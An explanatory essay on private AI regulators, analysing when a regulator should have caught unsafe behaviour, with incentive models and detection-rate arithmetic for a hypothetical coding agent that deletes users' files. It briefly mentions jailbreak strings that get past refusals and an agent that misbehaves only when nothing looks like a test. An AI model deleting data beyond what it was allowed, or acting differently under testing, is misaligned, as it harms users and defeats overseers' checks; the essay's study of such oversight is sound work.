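# When Should a Private AI Regulator Have Detected Unsafe Behaviour? Setting a Fair Standard

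## Private AI regulators, and what it means to miss something

A private AI regulator is a company or nonprofit that holds a government licence to test AI systems and oversee the companies that build them. Those companies would pay its fees, and the law would require them to hire a regulator but let them choose which one. No such regulator exists yet in full form, but several proposals would create them. Under any of them, a private regulator will eventually approve a system that goes on to do harm, and somebody will have to decide whether the regulator did its job badly or was just unlucky.

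A private AI regulator may lose money or its licence for missing unsafe behaviour. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) proposes that governments take back a payment from regulators that "failed to detect unsafe behaviour that they should have". It is hard to decide what a regulator should have detected, because it can run only so many tests, the AI system may change after the tests end, and whoever judges the regulator already knows what went wrong.

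### How a regulatory market works

The main account of the model is *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, a large AI developer that the scheme would probably regulate. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a preprint dating from December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI as fast as the technology changes, while the companies have the skill but no democratic mandate. They therefore propose that government decide what regulation must achieve and private regulators work out how to achieve it.

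Under private AI regulation, the government sets the required outcomes, which can be numbers (a ceiling on accident rates for self-driving cars) or principles (keeping public confidence in road safety). Developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, which writes requirements, monitors data and builds testing tools. With the government's authorisation, the regulator may also fine its customers. Developers can switch regulators, and they choose by cost and efficiency. In theory they cannot choose a regulator for its leniency, because every regulator has to achieve the government's outcomes to keep its licence.

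The developer pays the private regulator under a contract. The government pays for the overseer, the public body that licenses private regulators and judges their work. Hadfield and Clark think this could cost the public less than direct regulation, since the overseer would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. They warn that the overseer will still need secure funding and its own technical staff.

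A similar arrangement already exists in medicine. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, device makers buy audits from authorised private firms, and the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the results. Programme staff observe some of the audits. Clark and Hadfield report that the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018. However, these auditors check companies against quality-management standards, and that work is easier to judge than an open-ended search for bad behaviour in an AI system.

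To get a licence, a private regulator has to show that its methods achieve the government's outcome. Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that somebody uses an advanced AI model to help make a biological weapon. In their example, the private regulators would be red-teaming companies, which attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A government expert group would assess each applicant against a general principle, roughly that its work justifies high confidence that a model can withstand state-of-the-art attempts at misuse. The group would also define "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art", and would revise those definitions as it learned from the licensees. That is sensible in a young field, but it means the standard may change between the day of a test and the day somebody judges the test.

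A private regulator must keep passing checks to keep its licence. For self-driving cars, the overseer might track accidents and estimate how much of any excess comes from one regulator's customers. In banking, it might audit random samples of transactions. For drones, it might attack the systems itself to test the regulator's procedures. A regulator that fails can lose its licence, or have it suspended or made conditional. After a harm, people will want to know whether the regulator should have caught a particular fault in a particular system, but accident totals and random samples can only show whether it does worse than its rivals over many cases.

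The threat also has to be believable. Credit rating agencies, which grade the riskiness of bonds, kept their official approval in the United States after the 2008 financial crisis. By then so many financial rules relied on their ratings that, as Clark and Hadfield explain, the government could not credibly threaten to withdraw that approval. An AI overseer with only two competent regulators would face much the same problem.

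For now the model is mostly a proposal. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, offers voluntary state credentials to AI auditors. But it does not require any developer to buy an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### Evaluation, elicitation and detection rate

A private regulator's basic tool is the evaluation, in which a tester gives an AI system a set of tasks, then records and scores what it does. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes how professional evaluators already do this, usually under contract to the companies whose systems they test. Modern AI systems can respond differently to the same task on different runs, so testers repeat tasks many times because a single clean run proves very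 little.

The results of an evaluation depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into making a system show what it can do, through prompts, tools and further training. In red teaming, for example, a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request whenever a tester makes it in plain words. But researchers have trained other models to produce strings of apparently meaningless characters that get past the refusal when a user adds them to the request. A tester who makes only plain requests will therefore report that the chatbot is safe, even though a tester with these strings would find it unsafe.

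An AI agent may behave unsafely in ways that a user would not ask for, such as deleting files it should not have touched. Eliciting this behaviour means building situations in which it might occur, such as a nearly full disk or an ambiguous instruction to "tidy up".

The detection rate is the probability that a private regulator finds unsafe behaviour that is present. Bova and colleagues use a version of it in a mathematical model of regulatory markets, the chance that a regulator exposes an unsafe company. They set this chance at zero for a regulator that invests nothing in testing and below one for a regulator that invests properly, so even the good regulator in their model lets some unsafe companies through.

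A real regulator's detection rate will vary with the type of unsafe behaviour. The same team might almost always catch an agent that leaks passwords but usually miss one that rarely deletes a folder. Nobody can work out these rates from a list of approvals, because a regulator that tests nothing will still have a perfect record if all its customers happen to be safe.

### Four explanations for a failure after approval

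Suppose a regulator approves a system and unsafe behaviour surfaces later. There are four basic explanations.

1. The behaviour was absent when the regulator tested the system.
2. The behaviour was present but out of reach: no test available at the time would have shown it.
3. The regulator overlooked it: an available test would have shown it, but the regulator did not run that test or misread the result.
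4. The regulator concealed it: it saw the behaviour and did not report it.

A miss, in the sense that matters here, is unsafe behaviour that was present when the private regulator tested the system and that it did not find. Absent behaviour therefore cannot be a miss. Hadfield and Clark mention medical devices that go on learning and updating their software after they enter service, and nobody could fairly blame a tester for what such a device learned the following spring. (One could blame a regulator for failing to test again after an update, but that is a different complaint.)

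The case is less clear when the software stays the same but its use changes. As Hadfield and Clark point out, developers cannot anticipate every use of a general-purpose system. Regulators cannot either. If a customer gives an approved agent a new kind of work and it misbehaves, a workable test is whether the approved version would have misbehaved on the same task on the day of the evaluation. If so, the behaviour was already present, even if no tester could have been expected to think of the task.

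Concealment is not a miss either, because the regulator did find the behaviour. It is a question of honesty, and judging it requires evidence of what people knew and what they left out. Clark and Hadfield discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of its safety oversight to Boeing. After the crashes, press reports said that Boeing managers had discouraged employees from reporting problems they had found with the aircraft's software. A private regulator is more independent of the developer than an employee is, but it still wants the developer to renew its contract. Rif Saurous, who works at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts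 an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

That leaves unsafe behaviour that the regulator could not have detected and unsafe behaviour that it could have detected but overlooked. Both are misses, and a fair standard has to distinguish between them.

Some cases are easy to judge. The same preprint cites a 2011 US Department of Transportation report on the FAA's audits from 2005 to 2008, which found 45 instances in which the FAA missed failures in the certification of safety systems. In one, there was no evidence that anyone had performed critical tests on a new engine component. Everyone involved knew that those tests existed and mattered, so the FAA could clearly have detected anything they would have revealed.

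The diesel emissions scandal is a harder case. Carmakers built software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and adjusted its performance to pass. (Clark and Hadfield name Volvo, though the article they link to is about Volkswagen.) Repeating the official test would never have exposed the software, because it was designed to pass that test. Measuring emissions on an open road might well have exposed it, because there would have been no test to detect. Whether the testers overlooked the dirty emissions or had no way to find them depends on whether road measurement counts as an available test. "Available" can mean that the equipment existed somewhere, that a competent tester would have thought to use it, or that the tester could have paid for it out of the fee.

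These readings lead to very different verdicts. On the loosest one, almost every miss is the regulator's fault, since with hindsight and unlimited money some test would nearly always have worked. It is more useful to define a culpable miss narrowly, as one that a competent private regulator with the same access and a reasonable budget would probably have avoided. Every term in that definition needs to be specified, which is easier to do with an example.

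### The coding agent

In a hypothetical case, a developer builds a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on a user's own files. A licensed private regulator tests it on 2,000 tasks at 10 dollars a run, for a total of 20,000 dollars. The regulator sees no unauthorised deletion of data and approves the agent. Six months later, user logs show such deletions in about 1 task in 1,000. If users run 50,000 tasks a day, that is about 50 deletions daily.

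The regulator's best defence would be that the behaviour was absent from the version it approved. To check this, an investigator needs the developer's update history and a stored copy of that version. The investigator can run the copy many times on each task where the agent later deleted data. If the copy never deletes anything, and the deletions in the logs begin shortly after an update, the defence looks strong. If the developer has not kept a copy, it may be impossible to establish whether the approved version would have deleted data.

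To show that it could not have detected the deletions, the regulator would need evidence that they depended on conditions no tester could reproduce at the time. For example, the agent might delete data only in projects with months of leftover files, or only when nothing around it looks like a test. The relevant facts are what researchers had published by the approval date and what other regulators were doing. The developer's conduct also matters. If the developer refused to provide a realistic copy of a user's workspace, even a competent regulator could not have run a test that needed one.

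Evidence that the regulator overlooked the deletions would lie mostly in its own files. It matters how many of the 2,000 tasks gave the agent any data to delete. If 1,900 of them asked for a short program in an empty folder, the regulator in effect ran 100 relevant trials. The scoring method matters too, because an automatic scorer that checks only whether the finished code works will pass an agent that wiped a directory along the way. The regulator saw no deletions, but some may have occurred, and somebody would have to reread the 2,000 records to find out.

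Bad luck is harder to classify. Suppose that the tasks were realistic, the scoring was careful and the records are clean. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a run of 2,000 tasks produces two deletions on average, but a particular run can still produce none. A run of 20,000 tasks would very probably have caught the problem, at a cost of 200,000 dollars. Only the price prevented that test, so whether the regulator overlooked the deletions or could not have reached them may depend on whether price is taken into account.

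Proving concealment would require another kind of evidence, such as a flagged record that the final report omits, an earlier draft that contains a warning, a message from the developer asking for softer wording, or testimony from someone who was there. The regulator and the developer hold most of this material, and neither has much reason to volunteer it.

The explanations can also overlap. Perhaps the approved version deleted data in 1 task in 5,000, and an update in the fourth month raised that to 1 in 1,000. In that case the regulator did miss something, but it was five times rarer than it appears in the logs, and much harder to find with 2,000 tasks.

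## Why a regulator's pay would depend on what it should have detected

If the coding agent's regulator did overlook the deletions, it would still keep its fee under an ordinary contract. Careful testing costs more than careless testing, so the regulator would have little financial reason to do better next time. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem and compared two ways for a government to add to a regulator's fee. A regulator receives a bounty incentive only when it catches unsafe behaviour. Every regulator receives a vigilant incentive, but the government takes it back from any regulator that missed unsafe behaviour.

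Bova and colleagues conclude that bounties fail and that vigilant incentives can work. In the 2024 journal version, they call regulators "auditors" and bounties "Adversarial Incentives", but the core of the model is the same.

### The model

Regulators move first, each choosing to be either low-quality or high-quality, which means spending more on tools and staff. Before any government payment, the assumed net profit is 0 for a low-quality regulator and −1 for a high-quality one, because developers' fees do not cover its extra costs. The assumed probability of catching an unsafe developer is 0 for a low-quality regulator and, in the main example, 0.6 for a high-quality one.

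Developers racing to bring a new AI capability to market then see what kind of regulator they have and decide how to behave. A developer that skips safety work moves faster and usually wins, but it risks a disaster. If the regulator catches it, it has to slow to half the speed of a safe developer. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional developers are safe only under a high-quality regulator.

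The government wants high-quality regulators but cannot observe their quality. Paying every regulator the same amount would not change their incentives, since low quality would still cost them 1 less. The payment has to depend on something the government can observe, such as whether a regulator reports an unsafe developer, or whether an incident occurs after the regulator raised no alarm.

Bova and colleagues simulate 50 regulators and 50 developers who mostly copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something different. They focus mainly on what they call the "dilemma zone", where developers left to themselves would act unsafely although society would be better off if they acted safely.

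### Why bounties fail

The table shows a regulator's expected profit per developer, calculated from Bova and colleagues' formulas with a government payment of 1.2.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, high-quality regulator | Bounty, low-quality regulator | Vigilant, high-quality regulator | Vigilant, low-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.568 | 0 |
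| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, the low-quality regulator does better in every row. A bounty above about 1.67 would let a high-quality regulator cover its costs by catching developers who are always unsafe. But conditional developers behave safely once they see a high-quality regulator, which leaves it with nobody to catch and a profit of −1, however large the bounty is. It then stops investing, and the developers go back to being unsafe. In the simulations, no regulator ends up investing in good testing, and Bova and colleagues say that spending more on bounties would not reduce the risk.

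They also object to bounties on practical grounds. A regulator that depends on bounties has a reason to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when developers are behaving well. Bounties could also create hostility between regulators and AI companies, where many advocates of AI safety work. A rating system that gave the highest marks to regulators who reported the most violations would in effect be a bounty system. They do not object to ordinary bug bounties, in which a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in its own software, because companies offer these voluntarily and generally aren't punished for the flaws found.

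A vigilant incentive works better because it pays a high-quality regulator even when the regulator's presence has deterred developers from behaving unsafely. With conditional developers, a high-quality regulator earns 0.2, while a low-quality one loses the payment and earns 0.

With developers who are always safe, however, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, because there is no unsafe behaviour to miss. This causes some backsliding in the simulations. While every regulator is high-quality, conditional developers act like developers who are always safe, so the market can drift towards always-safe developers. Regulators can then cut their testing without losing any money, and once enough of them do, unsafe behaviour becomes profitable again. Many, but not all, regulators in the dilemma zone end up high-quality.

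Bova and colleagues also mixed the two incentives and found that the market collapsed when bounties made up 20% of the money, but could survive when they made up 10%. The table's formulas suggest that this is because a high-quality regulator with conditional developers never collects a bounty, so it receives only the vigilant part of the money. That part is 0.96 when bounties make up 20%, slightly less than the extra cost of good testing, and 1.08 when they make up 10%, slightly more. A government that paid 2 instead of 1.2 could put 40% into bounties and still cover the cost. The collapse at 20% was therefore probably due more to the small payment than to any danger in mixing the incentives.

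### How large the payment must be

The government's payment is g. High-quality and low-quality regulators earn profits of r_h and r_l before the payment, and their chances of catching an unsafe developer are p_h and p_l.

A regulator facing conditional developers can work out its best choice by reasoning backwards. If it chooses high quality, the developers behave safely, it misses nothing, and it earns r_h + g. If it chooses low quality, the developers are unsafe and it keeps the payment only if it catches them. The model puts the chance of that at p_l², so it earns r_l + g × p_l². High quality is more profitable when

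r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l²

which rearranges to

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

With r_l = 0, r_h = −1 and p_l = 0, the government's payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of good testing. Bova and colleagues use 1.2, partly so that regulators learn faster. If low-quality regulators had a detection rate (p_l) of 0.5, the minimum would rise to about 1.33, because they would sometimes keep the payment.

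A high-quality regulator's detection rate, 0.6, has to be high enough to make developers behave safely. Once they do, the regulator has no unsafe behaviour left to detect, so its detection rate does not appear in the formula.

Neither version of the paper explains why the detection rate is squared. The most likely reason is that developers race in pairs and a regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both. But squaring the rate is hard to reconcile with an appendix to the 2024 version, which reports that a payment of 2 moves regulators toward high quality even when developers are always unsafe. With the square, a high-quality regulator would then earn −1 + 2 × 0.36 = −0.28, less than the 0 a low-quality regulator earns. Without the square, it would earn 0.2. Perhaps the published table and the simulation used different formulas. The minimum payment is 1 under either formula, because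 p_l is 0.

### "Should have detected" in the equations

The written recommendation of Bova and colleagues covers only unsafe behaviour that a regulator should have detected. In their equations, however, a regulator loses the payment for every miss, including those that no regulator could have avoided. A high-quality regulator whose developers are always unsafe therefore expects to earn

−1 + 1.2 × 0.6² = −1 + 1.2 × 0.36 = −0.568.

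The regulator loses the payment 64% of the time despite doing exactly what the government wanted. If the government followed the written recommendation and judged every case correctly, the regulator would keep every payment and earn 0.2.

This discrepancy matters little in the model, because in the outcome Bova and colleagues hope for, good regulators deter all unsafe behaviour and have none to miss. That makes sense if unsafe behaviour is a choice, like skipping safety work to win a race. But the coding agent's developer never chose to delete anybody's files, and it may have spent heavily on safety. A strict regulator can make a developer try harder, but it cannot deter a fault the developer does not know about. So good regulators with well-meaning customers will still miss some unsafe behaviour, and under the rule in the equations they would lose money for it.

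In the model, the harsh rule has one advantage when AI systems carry so little risk that, by the model's measure, society gains from developers hurrying. Those developers stay unsafe whatever their regulator does, so high-quality regulators lose money and give up, and nobody slows the developers down. Bova and colleagues regard this as a failsafe. They compare it with a government regulator that has the same detection rate and always tests thoroughly. The government regulator reduces risk more, but it also slows down many developers whose speed would benefit society.

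An accurate "should have detected" rule would weaken the failsafe. High-quality regulators would earn 0.2 even when developers were always unsafe, so they would keep testing developers and slowing them down. But Bova and colleagues say that overregulation stops being an important concern once the harm to people outside the AI companies is large enough. Private AI regulators are mainly supposed to prevent that sort of harm.

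### When the overseer makes mistakes

A real overseer will sometimes punish competent regulators and let careless ones off. Neither version of the paper includes such errors. The model extension below is new and deliberately simple.

Let d be the probability that a careless regulator loses its payment, and f the probability that a competent one does. The competent regulator expects to earn r_h + g(1 − f), and the careless one r_l + g(1 − d). Competence is more profitable when

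r_h + g(1 − f) > r_l + g(1 − d)

or, provided that d is greater than f,

g > (r_l − r_h) / (d − f).

If the overseer always catches careless regulators and never punishes competent ones, d is 1, f is 0 and the minimum payment is 1, as before. If careless regulators instead lose the payment half the time and competent ones a tenth of the time, the minimum rises to 1 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 2.5. At the original payment of 1.2, a competent regulator would then earn 0.08 and a careless one 0.60, so the scheme would reward carelessness.

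| Careless regulators lose payment (d) | Competent regulators lose payment (f) | Payment must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 0% | 2 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | No payment is enough |

Being stricter does not necessarily help. An overseer that punishes 90% of careless regulators and 50% of competent ones needs the same minimum payment as an overseer that punishes 50% and 10%. The minimum payment depends on how well the overseer can tell the two kinds of regulator apart. If it simply punished whichever regulator had the worst accident, and accidents were mostly bad luck, it would punish careless and competent regulators at nearly the same rate. Pay would then vary mostly with luck and, like a flat fee, would give regulators little reason to test carefully.

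An inaccurate standard is therefore expensive even if it is lenient. When the minimum payment is 2.5, the government pays a competent regulator an average of 2.25 per developer after taking some payments back, compared with 1 under a perfect standard. The government could instead spend some of that difference on better investigations. If these raised d from 0.5 to 0.7 and left f at 0.1, the minimum payment would fall to about 1.67.

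The extension treats d and f as fixed, which is a large simplification. A careless regulator whose customers all happen to be safe has no unsafe behaviour to miss, so an accurate overseer would never punish it. In reality, d would vary with developers' behaviour, which depends partly on the regulators.

### Can developers see a regulator's quality?

Vigilant incentives work in the model because developers behave better when they see that their regulator is good. This is at least partly realistic, since a developer gives the regulator access to its system, answers the regulator's questions and reads the regulator's reports. In the coding agent case, the developer would know whether the regulator had asked for realistic workspaces or had tested the agent in empty folders. The developer would find it much harder to judge whether the regulator could catch a fault that neither of them had thought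 of.

If developers could not see a regulator's quality at all, the scheme would fail at a payment of 1.2, because investing in quality would no longer change how the regulator's own customers behaved. A high-quality regulator earns less than a low-quality one whether developers are always safe (0.2 against 1.2) or always unsafe (−0.568 against 0), so low quality would be the better choice under any mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour.

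Developers who can see quality can also shop for a lenient regulator. Bova and colleagues leave this out, because their model simply matches each developer with a regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to prevent it, but they also warn that the government will need effective threats against regulators that "skimp on performance to win the business of targets". Their argument therefore assumes that the government can already recognise bad regulators, and a government that could do this reliably would have much less need for vigilant incentives.

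Bova and colleagues assume that high-quality regulators earn less, partly because they expect developers to pay more to regulators who are likely to judge them favourably. They add that this assumption may not always hold, since some developers might pay extra for a prestigious regulator, particularly if a rival could show its users a more reliable evaluation. And if good testing turned out to be very expensive, the government might be able to recognise high-quality regulators before they tested anything. It could then base its payments on that knowledge instead of waiting for a regulator to miss unsafe behaviour.

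### Will the overseer find out about misses?

A regulator cannot report what it did not find, so the government overseeing it has to learn about missed unsafe behaviour from somebody else. In the model's payoffs, the government always learns about these misses. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this is demanding, because the government would have to understand the newest AI systems and monitor developers independently. They describe private regulators as a complement to government monitoring, not a substitute for it.

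The extension indicates how much weak monitoring would raise the payment. If the overseer discovered only half of the cases in which a careless regulator had missed something, d could not exceed 0.5, so the payment would have to be more than 2 even if the overseer never punished a competent regulator by mistake. If it discovered only a tenth of them, the payment would have to be more than 10.

The government overseer can discover unsafe behaviour that a private regulator missed because it looks later and has far more evidence. In a single day, the coding agent's users run 25 times as many tasks as the regulator did in its whole test, so deletions that never appeared in the test would soon appear in users' complaints. The government still needs private regulators because some people have already lost their files by then, and the regulator's job was to prevent that.

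This kind of discovery also depends on somebody noticing the harm. A user will probably notice a missing folder, but may never notice that the agent left a security hole in a program. If regulators lost money only for misses that were later discovered, they would have good reason to focus on obvious failures and neglect hidden ones.

Rival regulators could provide some of the missing information. Hadfield and Clark suggest that rivals would have an incentive to monitor each other and expose any that cheated to win customers. That would probably help, but a regulator that gains business when a rival is discredited also has a reason to exaggerate, as it would under a bounty.

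If the scheme succeeds and regulators deter most unsafe behaviour, there will be few incidents by which to judge them. Bova and colleagues expect that smaller lapses would then attract more attention and that people might demand higher standards. They think it may often be fair to judge regulators by how well they spot these lapses, as long as the methods for finding them also help against serious dangers. But a regulator could then lose its payment for a miss that nobody would have blamed on it a few years earlier.

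They also recommend that governments track regulators' detection rates. Doing so is itself a research problem. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), for example, models how likely a set of tests is to reveal that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold.

### Will competent regulators join?

If the payment is 1.2, a competent regulator earns 0.2 on a contract that goes well and loses 1 when the government takes the payment back. It needs five good contracts to make up for one bad one. If it expects to lose the payment on more than one contract in six, it would do better to stay out of the market.

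A larger payment can offset more bad luck. With a payment of 2.5, a competent regulator that loses it a tenth of the time still earns 1.25 on average. But a large firm with dozens of customers can rely on that average more than a small nonprofit with two, which may already have spent the money when the government asks for it back.

Bova and colleagues admit that it would be odd for a company to choose a business in which one failure to detect unsafe behaviour might ruin it. Their model avoids the problem by assuming that low-quality regulators are indifferent between joining the market and staying out, which they say is unlikely in practice. They cite separate work by Han, one of the three, which found that getting people to take part in a scheme can matter as much as getting them to comply. They suggest paying new regulators to enter, and note that stronger deterrence would leave less unsafe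 behaviour to miss. Taxpayers, developers or users would have to bear the cost.

Regulators might also protect themselves by turning away risky customers, which the model does not allow. A developer with a very novel system or a poor safety record is most likely to cost a regulator its payment. If competent regulators refused to work with it, the law would still require it to hire somebody, so it would probably end up with a careless regulator, and the most dangerous systems would get the worst testing.

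The small number of leading AI developers makes matters worse. When Bova and colleagues reduced the number of developers in their simulation from 50 to 10, vigilant incentives became less effective because the developers' behaviour was noisier. Hadfield and Clark raise the more basic problem that if only two or three companies build a particular type of AI, there may not be enough work to support several competing regulators.

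In an appendix to the 2024 version, Bova and colleagues consider a fine for regulators who negligently fail to prevent a disaster. In their simulation, a high enough fine eliminates low-quality regulation except where the risks are lowest. But they warn that competent regulators must be unlikely to receive a large fine, or there might be "no participation in the auditing market whatsoever". They say a competent regulator would be safe if its detection rate were high, or if strong evidence showed that it had done everything it could and had not misled anyone about how confident they should be.

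That is the closest they come to defining what a regulator should have detected, and "everything it could" is a very demanding standard. Read literally, it would put the coding agent's regulator at fault for not running a test that cost ten times as much.

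## How much a limited test budget can detect

The coding agent's regulator ran 2,000 tasks, saw no unauthorised deletions and approved the agent, which later deleted data in about 1 task in 1,000. To judge that miss fairly, an investigator needs to know how likely a test of that size was to detect the problem. The calculation is simple, but it relies on conditions that real tests often don't meet.

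### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Let q be the probability that the agent deletes data on any one task. It completes one task without a deletion with probability 1 − q, and n tasks in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that the regulator sees at least one deletion is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If an agent behaves unsafely in 1 of every 1,000 runs (q = 1/1,000) and the regulator tests it 2,000 times (n = 2,000), the chance of seeing unsafe behaviour at least once is about 86%. If many equally careful regulators ran this test on the same agent, roughly one in seven would see no unsafe behaviour. The table gives the chance of detection for other rates and budgets, assuming each run costs 10 dollars.

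| True rate of deletion | 2,000 runs (20,000 dollars) | 5,000 runs (50,000 dollars) | 20,000 runs (200,000 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 33% | 63% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 39% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 5% | 18% |

The chance of detection depends on q × n, the expected number of deletions during the test, so a behaviour that is ten times rarer costs ten times as much to find. A regulator with 20,000 dollars would usually miss an agent that deleted data in 1 task in 10,000, even though that agent would delete data about five times a day if users ran 50,000 tasks a day.

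The table also assumes that the regulator tests for only one kind of unsafe behaviour. If it splits 2,000 runs equally among ten kinds, each needing its own tasks, only 200 runs test for deletions. Its chance of catching the 1-in-1,000 problem then falls from 86% to 18%.

### What a clean result rules out

A regulator that has seen no deletions can ask how high the true rate might still be. The usual method is to find the rate at which a clean test would have been only 5% likely:

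(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q, so the answer is roughly q = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 2,000 clean runs, 3/n is 1 in 667. If the agent deleted data more often than that, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of catching it. But at a rate just under 1 in 667, an agent doing 50,000 tasks a day would still delete data almost 75 times a day.

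Drug-safety researchers use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients, the number the researchers thought they could recruit within two years to meet their regulatory obligations. They calculated beforehand that if no patient had liver trouble, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. An AI regulator could publish the same kind of figure before it starts testing, so that everyone would know how much a clean result could show.

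### When 2,000 runs are worth fewer

What a test can detect depends on more than the number of runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. For the coding agent, the 86% figure holds only if the runs are independent, the tasks resemble real use, and the grader (the person or program that scores each run) recognises any deletion.

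Suppose the regulator wrote only 100 different tasks and ran each 20 times. If 1 task in 1,000 always triggers a deletion and the rest never do, the repeats add nothing, and the regulator's chance of finding the problem is about 10%. If instead 1 task in 100 is risky, and the agent deletes data on a tenth of its attempts at a risky task, the average rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of detection is about 59%. Running 2,000 different tasks once each would raise the chance to 86% in both cases for the same computing bill, although somebody would have to write 1,900 more tasks.

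Unrealistic tasks can reduce the chance of detection just as much. If 1,900 of the 2,000 tasks take place in empty folders, and the agent deletes data in 1 in 1,000 of the tasks where there is something to delete, the chance of detection is again about 10%. A good regulator can raise that chance by choosing tasks that are more dangerous than ordinary use. If nearly full disks and vague instructions to tidy up make the agent ten times as likely to delete data, 300 such runs have a 95% chance of revealing the problem and cost only 3,000 dollars. With ordinary tasks, the same chance would take about 3,000 runs.

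When the grader misses unsafe behaviour, the regulator observes a lower rate than the true one. If the grader recognises only half of all deletions, a problem that occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs is recorded in only 1 in 2,000, and 2,000 runs have a 63% chance of catching it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine standard sets of tasks, then used a language model to help search the records. The search found behaviour that the ordinary scores had not penalised, such as agents using the wrong credit card to book flights. It also found that one testing set-up had leaked data to the agent, which made those results worthless.

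People could not easily have read those records. They contain 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 115,000 per run, though much of that is probably the same text fed back into the model at every step. A regulator with 2,000 runs of similar length would have to rely on an automatic grader for most of the work, so it should find out how often the grader is wrong.

Defects in a test compound. If half of the tasks are irrelevant and the grader catches only half of the deletions in the rest, the regulator has the equivalent of 500 good runs and a 39% chance of detection. An investigator should therefore calculate the detection rate of the test that the regulator actually ran. A regulator that saw nothing despite an 86% chance of detection was unlucky, but one that spent the same money on a test with a 10% chance should have to justify that choice.

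### False alarms

A grader can also report deletions that never happened, or that the user had asked for. If it wrongly flags 1 clean run in 1,000, then 2,000 runs of a perfectly safe agent have an 86% chance of producing at least one false alarm. With 20,000 runs, a false alarm is almost certain. A regulator that refused approval after any alarm would refuse every agent if it ran enough tests.

Somebody has to check the flagged runs. If the grader wrongly flags 1 run in 200 and the agent deletes data in 1 run in 10,000, a test of 20,000 runs produces about 100 false alarms and two real deletions. Checking 102 flagged runs is manageable, but a tired reviewer who has just dismissed 60 false alarms could easily dismiss a real deletion too.

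More searching can also make one system look worse than another. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for studying drug safety, gives the example of medicines that discolour urine. Patients who take them get more medical tests, so doctors find more of their prostate cancers, and the medicines may appear to cause cancer. Similarly, an AI developer with a very thorough regulator may have a longer list of known faults than a rival whose system is no safer.

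The painkiller researchers expected a few liver problems among their patients even without the drug, so they included a comparison group. A regulator could similarly give some of its tasks to an earlier version of the agent or to human programmers, who also sometimes delete the wrong folder. This would make alarms easier to interpret, but it would leave less money for runs of the agent being tested.

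### When the danger keeps rising

Some dangers are better described by how severe they are than by how often they occur. For example, an AI system may be able to explain a published hacking technique but not break into a well-defended network by itself. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han place such abilities on a single scale of danger. Tests can be sensitive at some levels and nearly useless at others. A regulator's estimate of the danger is the highest level its tests have revealed.

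If the tests have a constant sensitivity r and the system is d levels past some danger threshold, the chance that the tests have not revealed the crossing is

e^(−r × d).

This closely resembles the calculation for the coding agent, because (1 − q)^n is approximately e^(−q × n) when q is small. Here, sensitivity times distance replaces the expected number of deletions.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han compare strong and weak tests on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Their results imply a sensitivity of 2 for the strong tests and 0.5 for the weak ones. If the danger rises by one level per time step, the strong tests reveal that it has crossed the threshold half a step late on average, and the weak ones about one and a half steps late. The weak tests have just under a 10% chance of never revealing it. The estimates of danger are also too low, by about half a level with strong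 tests and two levels with weak ones.

The results are much worse if the regulator has few tests for the higher levels. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is about 10% for the tests that started out strong and 40% for those that started out weak. If the threshold is above level 6, the chance exceeds 80% in both cases. A regulator with an excellent record on mild dangers may therefore be almost unable to detect severe ones.

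If testing covers only the severe dangers, nobody sees the system approaching the threshold, and the regulator may have no time to prepare. Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend dividing the budget between tests near the system's current level and tests well above it. They also expect competition between developers to shorten testing and reduce investment in new tests. In their simulation, early investment in tests keeps estimates accurate for a while, but the error rises suddenly once the systems exceed what the tests can measure.

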